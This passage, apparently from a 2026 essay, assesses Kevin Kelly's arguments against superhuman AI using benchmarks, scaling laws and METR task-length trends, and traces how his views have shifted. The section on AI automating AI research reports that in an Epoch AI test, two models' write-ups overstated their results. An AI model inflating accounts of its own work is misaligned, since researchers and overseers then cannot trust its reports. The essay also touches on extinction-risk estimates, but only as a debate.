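Specialized programs still outperform general models in other areas. No language model plays chess as well as Stockfish or has replaced AlphaFold, though a general model can run either program as a tool.

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, because its freelance projects range from architecture to video animation. Each project is judged against a human professional's work, so a single general model is compared with a different specialist each time. The latest score is 41.3%, and "none of them very well" no longer describes a system that matches professionals on two projects in five. The system still fails on most projects, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own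 employees.

General models have also improved at tasks they weren't trained for. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an AI must work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

A sympathetic reader of Kelly's essay suggested in The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, that if Kelly was right, a commitment to general intelligence would hamstring AI research. Instead, the companies that pursued general models built the strongest systems.

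The way people now use these models gives Kelly a better defence. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, that artificial general intelligence may arrive as a society of agents instead of a single mind. They also argue, as Neely (2026) reports in *Agent networks*, that a good system for dividing up work can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas had made a similar case with Evans in March in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which calls intelligence "high-dimensional and relational". Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models produce a kind of internal debate, in which different perspectives question and check one another, and that encouraging this debate makes the answers more accurate.

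This resembles the "society of mind" that Kelly borrowed from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. But the members are often copies of one general model with different instructions, as in the team of 950 Claude agents. Dividing the work among them improves the system without making any of them a specialist in Kelly's sense, since each could do another's job. His claim that a general system cannot outperform specialised ones is **wrong** as a rule, though it still holds in chess and protein folding.

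### Does human-like thought need human-like tissue?

In his third claim, Kelly responded to believers in the Singularity, who think silicon can do whatever a brain does. They rely on a result in the theory of computing that any general-purpose computer can do what any other can, given unlimited time and memory. Kelly replied that no real computer has unlimited time. He argued that two machines made of very different materials won't produce the same thinking at the same speed, so the only way to get a very human-like thought process is to run it on "very human-like wet tissue". He added that growing such tissue would be expensive, while people can already make a human in nine months.

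Kelly's argument is weakest where it moves from "different materials" to "too slow". Suppose a computer needs k steps to imitate one step in a brain, but takes its steps s times faster. It keeps up whenever s is at least as large as k. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip goes through billions of cycles, so silicon can be very inefficient and still keep up. Nobody knows k for a whole human brain, so Kelly could still be right that a computer would be too slow, but the theory doesn't settle it.

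Turing tests offer some evidence about behaviour. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human-like persona. They picked LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

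A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested whether a smaller language and a less familiar culture would let judges identify the machine. In 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which is no better than guessing.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely in *A Rigorous Turing Test* and got the opposite result. Only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Their keywords include GPT-4, an older model, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the stricter rules and how much from the model.

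These experiments show that silicon can produce human-like conversation in real time, at least for a few minutes, but not that the process behind it is human-like. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same distinction, noting that the Turing test measures only outward familiarity. Kelly's claim was about the thought process. It is **open** because nobody has built a human-like mind in either material to compare. The claim matters less than it seemed to in 2017, now that machines can do so much human work without thinking as people do.

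### Is AI improving exponentially?

In his fourth claim, Kelly argued that intelligence must have a limit, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to have one. He also asked why people assume that this limit is far above human intelligence, and suggested that humans might already have reached it.

A limit on intelligence would not rule out superintelligence, which CITP says "only needs to outperform us". It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached that limit with a brain that runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal. Chess engines passed the best human players long ago, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so people were not at the limit in those fields. The general claim is **too vague to score** because Kelly didn't say how far away the limit is.

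The second part is easier to test. Kelly said he could find no evidence that AI was doubling in power at regular intervals. He said AIs were not getting twice as smart "every 3 years, or even every 10 years", and that only the inputs were growing exponentially. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computing power and complexity, so exponential effort adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

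A well-known scaling law seems to support him. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues measured how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls as its makers use more computing power. With a well-chosen model size, loss L falls with compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

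METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, instead measures the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long each task took people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months on METR's original chart, and that the updated chart shows some abilities still growing exponentially. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold in a year and about 500-fold in the three years that Kelly mentioned.

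The two measures can both be accurate because a small improvement in reliability can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If the rate falls to 0.5%, it has the same chance of finishing about 138 steps. Loss also includes the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove, so a modest fall in loss may accompany a large fall in avoidable mistakes. Companies now also train models by rewarding correct answers, which the 2020 scaling law does not cover.

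Intelligence also has no natural unit. If task length doubles every four months, its logarithm rises in a straight line, much like Kurzweil's levels. Whether the growth counts as exponential depends on whether we measure it in hours or doublings.

METR's trend is more robust than its individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short.

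The trend may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the chart-based estimates of task length were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR also found models weaker where success is hard to check. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The full title of the report behind the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

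Kelly's claim that only the inputs grow exponentially is **partly right**. It holds for a model's loss (its prediction error), where each further improvement takes far more input than the last. But he also said that no output was doubling on a regular schedule, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete has done so for years.

### Can AI make better AI?

The fifth claim returns to thinkism, with the same examples of cancer and colliders. The 2017 essay adds an argument about AI itself. Kelly argued that thought alone could not drive an intelligence explosion, because inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error.

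Epoch AI tested how well models do this kind of research by asking them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

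A month later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much more dramatic forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which amounts to superintelligence.

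Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, enough to fit a year's progress into seven months. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Either AI research had accelerated sharply or METR's estimate was too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

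The test and the forecast are compatible, because an AI can speed up human researchers by writing code and running experiments long before it can come up with a good new method by itself.

Neither is evidence against Kelly's claim that better AI takes experiments as well as thought, which is **right** so far. But he did not discuss the fact that AI experiments, unlike medical ones, run on computers, so nobody has to wait for a cell to divide or a patient to get worse. More chips allow more experiments at once, and cleverer researchers can learn from smaller ones. Large training runs still take weeks or months, so experiments still slow AI research, but much less than they slow medicine. Whether AI can take over enough of this work to start an intelligence explosion is **open**.

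### What the five claims leave possible

Felten pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims were true. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can lead in all of them. Specialists can work together, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence. A machine doesn't need to think like a person to outperform one, and a limit on intelligence may lie well above human level. Slow experiments would delay the results of superintelligence, but they would not prevent superintelligence itself.

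Kelly made the stronger claim he needed only in passing, writing that "no one entity will do all we do better." If he meant every human ability, a single exception would prove him right even if superintelligence arrived. If he meant nearly all human abilities, he was denying that superintelligence will ever exist as a single system. On that second reading, the forecast is **open**. No public model comes close to leading in everything, but the essay gives no reason why the list of exceptions should stop shrinking.

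He was also less certain than his title suggests. Near the end he wrote that he could be wrong, that researchers might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI Singularity was "greater than zero", though he thought it highly unlikely. He agreed with OpenAI and others worried about superhuman AI that people should build friendly AIs and work out how to give them values that match ours. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, saying we should prepare for it somewhat but not let it govern our other plans.

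## What Kelly has said since 2022, and whether his view shifted

Kelly has written and spoken about AI often since OpenAI released ChatGPT, five and a half years after he published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He has kept some of his earlier positions, softened others and dropped a few.

### Image generators and ChatGPT

Kelly first responded to programs that generate images from written descriptions, in "Picture Limitless Creativity at Your Fingertips", which *Wired* published about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. He accepted that these programs were creative in an everyday sense, but not in the rare sense of changing a whole field. In his TED talk, he had expected people to gravitate to art while robots did the efficient work. He softened that view in 2022, describing art that people and programs make together.

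In early 2023, Kelly discussed chatbots with the economics writer Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*. He thought AI was underhyped in the long run because it would change society over the coming centuries more than electricity or fire had. But he called the machine learning of the day overhyped. He said that of perhaps a dozen modes of human thinking, researchers had reproduced only perception and pattern matching, and had made no real progress on symbolic logic or deductive reasoning.

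That was a fair description of the first ChatGPT, which often got simple arithmetic wrong. Two years later AI systems were winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and Kelly has since dropped the claim.

Kelly kept most of his 2017 positions. He told Smith to expect thousands of species of AI, each better at its own job than a general AI would be. He also said that an AI running on silicon would always think like an alien, and that many expensive ones would be advertised as "consciousness-free". He compared ChatGPT to an intern whose drafts somebody has to check.

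He also said that giving an AI ethical guidelines was not difficult, because "it is just more code". The hard part, he said, was that people don't agree on what better ethics would be. He was right that people disagree, but developers don't write a language model's values as code. They train it on examples and feedback, then test it to find out what it has learned.

### Why the Singularity always looks near

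In early 2026 Kelly reissued "The Singularity Is Always Near", the essay Kurzweil answered in 2006. In it, Kelly argues that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before takeoff, so people at any date will think the Singularity is about to happen.

The mathematics is simple. If a quantity x doubles every D years, then moving the starting date by T years gives

x(t + T) = 2^(T/D) · x(t)

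T years later, the whole curve is multiplied by a constant, which only changes the vertical scale. Anyone who redraws the graph then to fit the same page gets the same picture. The quantity was about a thousandth of today's value ten doublings ago and will be about a thousand times today's value ten doublings from now, so the past looks flat and the future looks vertical. This is true at every date, so the "knee" in the curve appears at whatever date the graph is drawn.

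Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same observation in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Yet he opened the essay with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Gilman (2026), *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, a conversation published in September, Kelly said that people can see a singularity only in retrospect. He gave language as an example, saying that no caveman announced at the time that it was about to reorganise society. If he is right, neither he nor Altman can tell whether the takeoff has started.

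The argument works only for growth with a constant doubling time. In an intelligence explosion each AI builds the next one faster, so the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then all of them together take

T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T

Mathematically, the quantity becomes infinite at time 2T, though some physical limit would stop it first. This curve does have a special date, 2T, and people could see it approaching by timing the doublings. In early 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and its chart later showed a doubling time of about four months. The faster doubling might be the early stage of an explosion, but it might also come from a single improvement in training methods.

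A reader of Kelly's reissue raised a different objection, that the Singularity was always about phase transitions rather than rates. In a phase transition, the rules change suddenly although the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Water boils at 100 °C, for example, though nothing in a graph of its steadily rising temperature singles out that point. For AI, the equivalent might be the day a company would rather rely on AI researchers than on human ones. Kelly apparently agreed. In a reply written in the voice of the essay's author, the writer admits conflating such a transition with an intelligence explosion, and accepts that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the Singularity. If the reply is his, Kelly has softened his position. He is still right that the shape of an exponential curve is no evidence of an approaching takeoff, but it isn't evidence against a sudden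 change either.

### What language models have and lack

In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, published on The Technium in September 2025, Kelly compared AI researchers to the pioneers of electricity. He wrote that even Isaac Newton had confident theories of electricity that were profoundly wrong, and took this as a reason to expect that today's experts are mostly wrong about intelligence. He thinks intelligence is a compound of simpler elements that nobody has finished identifying.

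In early 2026, Kelly proposed a provisional list of three kinds of thinking in *Three Modes of Cognition*, on The Technium. The first, knowledge reasoning, comes from reading everything, and he wrote that language models already greatly exceed people at it. The second, world sense, is a grasp of how objects behave in space and time. Even a small child has some of it, knowing that things don't vanish when they are out of sight. Kelly credits world sense for Waymo's cars driving better than people do, and blames a shortage of it for the lack of useful robots. He thinks AI seriously lacks the third mode, continuous learning.

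This is his main explanation for why agents had not replaced human workers. A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so correcting it doesn't change them. Kelly wrote that ChatGPT forgets every correction by the next conversation. That overstates the problem, because ChatGPT has been able to save notes about its users since 2024. But these notes are closer to reminders than to skills, so they would not help it improve much at a job.

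Kelly expected the next sudden jump in ability to come when somebody solves continuous learning. He also expected mainstream adoption of AI over the following two years to depend hugely on progress in the two weaker modes. Both forecasts are **open**, but agents have improved a great deal in the meantime, as their scores on the Remote Labor Index show. Companies were also replacing their models every few months in 2026, not once a year as he had assumed, so a model that cannot learn from corrections on the job may soon be replaced by one that doesn't need them.

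Some of Kelly's readers disagree with him about what AI still lacks. One, commenting on another of his recent essays, argued that judgement forms only in something that suffers from its own mistakes, so more learning cycles won't produce it. Another thought the next leap would come from organising many intelligences, an idea the reader recalled from *The Inevitable* and that Bratton and colleagues share.

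### One dimension or many?

In 2017 Kelly stated flatly that "intelligence is not a single dimension", as quoted in The New Atlantis. In August 2026 he asked whether it has one dimension or many and answered that we don't know. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (Kelly, 2026), he gives the same answer about how to measure intelligence, what the smallest thing that could produce it would be, and whether people and machines share some universal ingredient.

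Kelly has softened his position, though he evidently still leans the same way. In the essay, he describes a vast space of possible minds and expects people to fill it with AIs built for particular jobs, such as proving theorems or managing the climate. But he had called "smarter than humans" meaningless on the grounds that intelligence has many dimensions, and he can't know the phrase is meaningless if he doesn't know whether intelligence has many dimensions.

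Kelly compares the missing theory of intelligence to the theory of heat. Engineers built inefficient steam engines for decades before they understood that power comes from a difference in temperature, not from temperature alone. With a theory of intelligence, a company might similarly learn whether a design was any good before spending $100 million on training. The theory might also show whether today's language models achieve 1% or 90% of what is physically possible on the same chip.

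One problem with the analogy is that powerful machines can arrive long before anyone understands them. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam had already changed mining and manufacturing when Sadi Carnot published the founding work on the theory in 1824.

That matters because Kelly now thinks there is "a good chance" that real alignment, which means getting an AI to have the values its makers intend, will require a theory of intelligence. He writes that we may have to know what the inside of a thinking machine should look like before we can build core values into it. He calls the present methods unscientific trial and error. He has dropped his 2023 view that ethics is just more code, which is the largest change in his statements about AI since ChatGPT.

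### Neither heaven nor extinction

The change has not made Kelly much more worried. He told Gilman that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with "nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me". He still doubts both extremes, as he did in 2017. He calls himself a protopian, someone who expects the world to get slightly and unevenly better while each improvement brings new problems.

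Gilman published the conversation in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years training advanced models at Anthropic and OpenAI, accused the industry of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two Anthropic researchers backed him publicly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026).

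They start from the fact that companies are trying to build AI that can improve itself. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system would share human goals, or how to stop it if it didn't. A company that stops on its own only lets a competitor take the lead. Samuel Marks, the other researcher, compared this to a security dilemma, in which each country arms itself because the others might.

Kelly's complaint about "nothing in between" doesn't rebut estimates that put the risk of extinction at 10% or 15%, because they leave most of the probability for other outcomes, including his own untidy middle course. A better objection, which Gilman passes on from Denise Hearn, is that the number appears to have no basis. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate it. But that applies to every estimate, including a confident "close to zero".

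Drawing on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, Gilman thinks Silicon Valley has repeated the error of earlier political movements that tried to bring the end of history into the present, with company bosses cast as prophets. This may explain why such predictions appeal to people who run AI companies, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are false.

Kelly and the researchers he disagrees with differ mainly on whether people will be able to control much more capable systems. He has moved towards their view, since he accepts that alignment is currently trial and error and may need a theory that doesn't exist. He has not explained why that theory should be developed in time, or why a delay wouldn't matter.

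### Ninety-nine percent by 2031

On 22 September 2026 Kelly told an audience in China that within five years 99% of AI would never come into contact with people. Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026) reports that he expects each person to deal with one or two chief agents while hundreds or thousands of others work behind them. He had told Smith in 2023 that nobody would ever encounter 90% of AIs, but he gave no date then. (In 2014 he had used 99% for something else, the share of specialists among the AIs that people do encounter.)

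The forecast is **open** until September 2031, and the result may depend on what we count. Suppose a programmer types a request of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and an agent uses 100,000 tokens to do the work and 500 to report back. Only 0.7% of the tokens passed between a person and an AI, so work of this kind already meets the forecast if we count tokens. It doesn't if we count agents, because this agent dealt with a person.

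Counting agents fits Kelly's description better. The largest AI companies could each take a random sample of the agents running on one day in September 2031, counting every running copy as a separate agent. They could then check how many exchanged a message with a person at any point in their work. The forecast comes true if no more than 1% did. For example, one assistant that talks with a person and directs 99 agents that don't would just meet this threshold.

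Kelly made a bolder prediction that within five years, more money might flow through an economy of agents than through the human one. This is **too vague to score** because he didn't say whether ordinary trading software counts. Programs already place many of the trades in currency markets, which turned over about $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025, roughly thirty times the world's daily output.

His other forecasts from the talk have clearer dates, and all are **open**. He said AI doctors might enter most people's daily lives within two years, and always-on personal agents, perhaps in smart glasses, might appear within three. He expected exoskeletons to be common within five years but said humanoid robots might need another ten to mature.

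Kelly warned the audience that he might be wrong. The day before, he had published old quotations from *Wired* in *Predicting the Present* (Kelly, 2026) and concluded that all predictions of the future are really predictions of the present. In one quotation, from 1993, Nicholas Negroponte expected more than one traveller in ten to wear a head-mounted computer display within five years. Kelly had made a similar mistake. He told Smith that when he first tried virtual reality in 1989, he felt sure it would change the world in five years.

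### A billion AIs instead of three

In 2014 Kelly predicted an oligarchy of two or three AIs that no newcomer could catch. He no longer expects it to last. In *Most Improbable Agent of You* (Kelly, October 2026), he accepts that making models bigger is currently the most reliable way to make them smarter, and that only a few organisations can afford it. But he thinks AI today is probably as centralised as it will ever be, and he would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four.

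His argument rests on falling costs. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability about every eight months, he writes, and chips get cheaper as well. If the price of computing halves every 24 months, the two trends together halve the cost every

1 / (1/8 + 1/24) = 6 months

That is twenty halvings in ten years, a factor of about a million, which would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $100. The eight-month figure matches a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, which gave a range of about 5 to 14 months. Even at 14 months the run would cost about $8,000, so Kelly's forecast that individuals will be able to afford to train a model like today's best within about a decade doesn't depend on the most favourable number. The forecast still requires both trends to last ten years, and it is **open**.

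He also thinks a personal AI will at some point be good enough for 99% of what people need, much as a gigabit internet connection is now. The comparison works for drafting letters, but less well in the agent economy he had described a month earlier, where agents negotiate prices with each other and each has to be as good as the one it is negotiating with. He expects giant data centres to disappear, and the controversy over them too, but thousands of hidden agents per person would need a lot of computing even if each one used little.

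Kelly still writes about the specialized AIs he predicted in 2014 and 2017, but his claim about them is weaker. In *New Units of Knowledge* (November 2026), he argued that people will turn to other AIs that are cheaper, faster or "smarter in some way" than their own. He no longer says that a general system must lose to them. He also allowed that AI may not be a "normal technology", which is what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a technology that spreads gradually and stays under human control, as electricity did. Kelly himself had compared AI to electricity in 2014.
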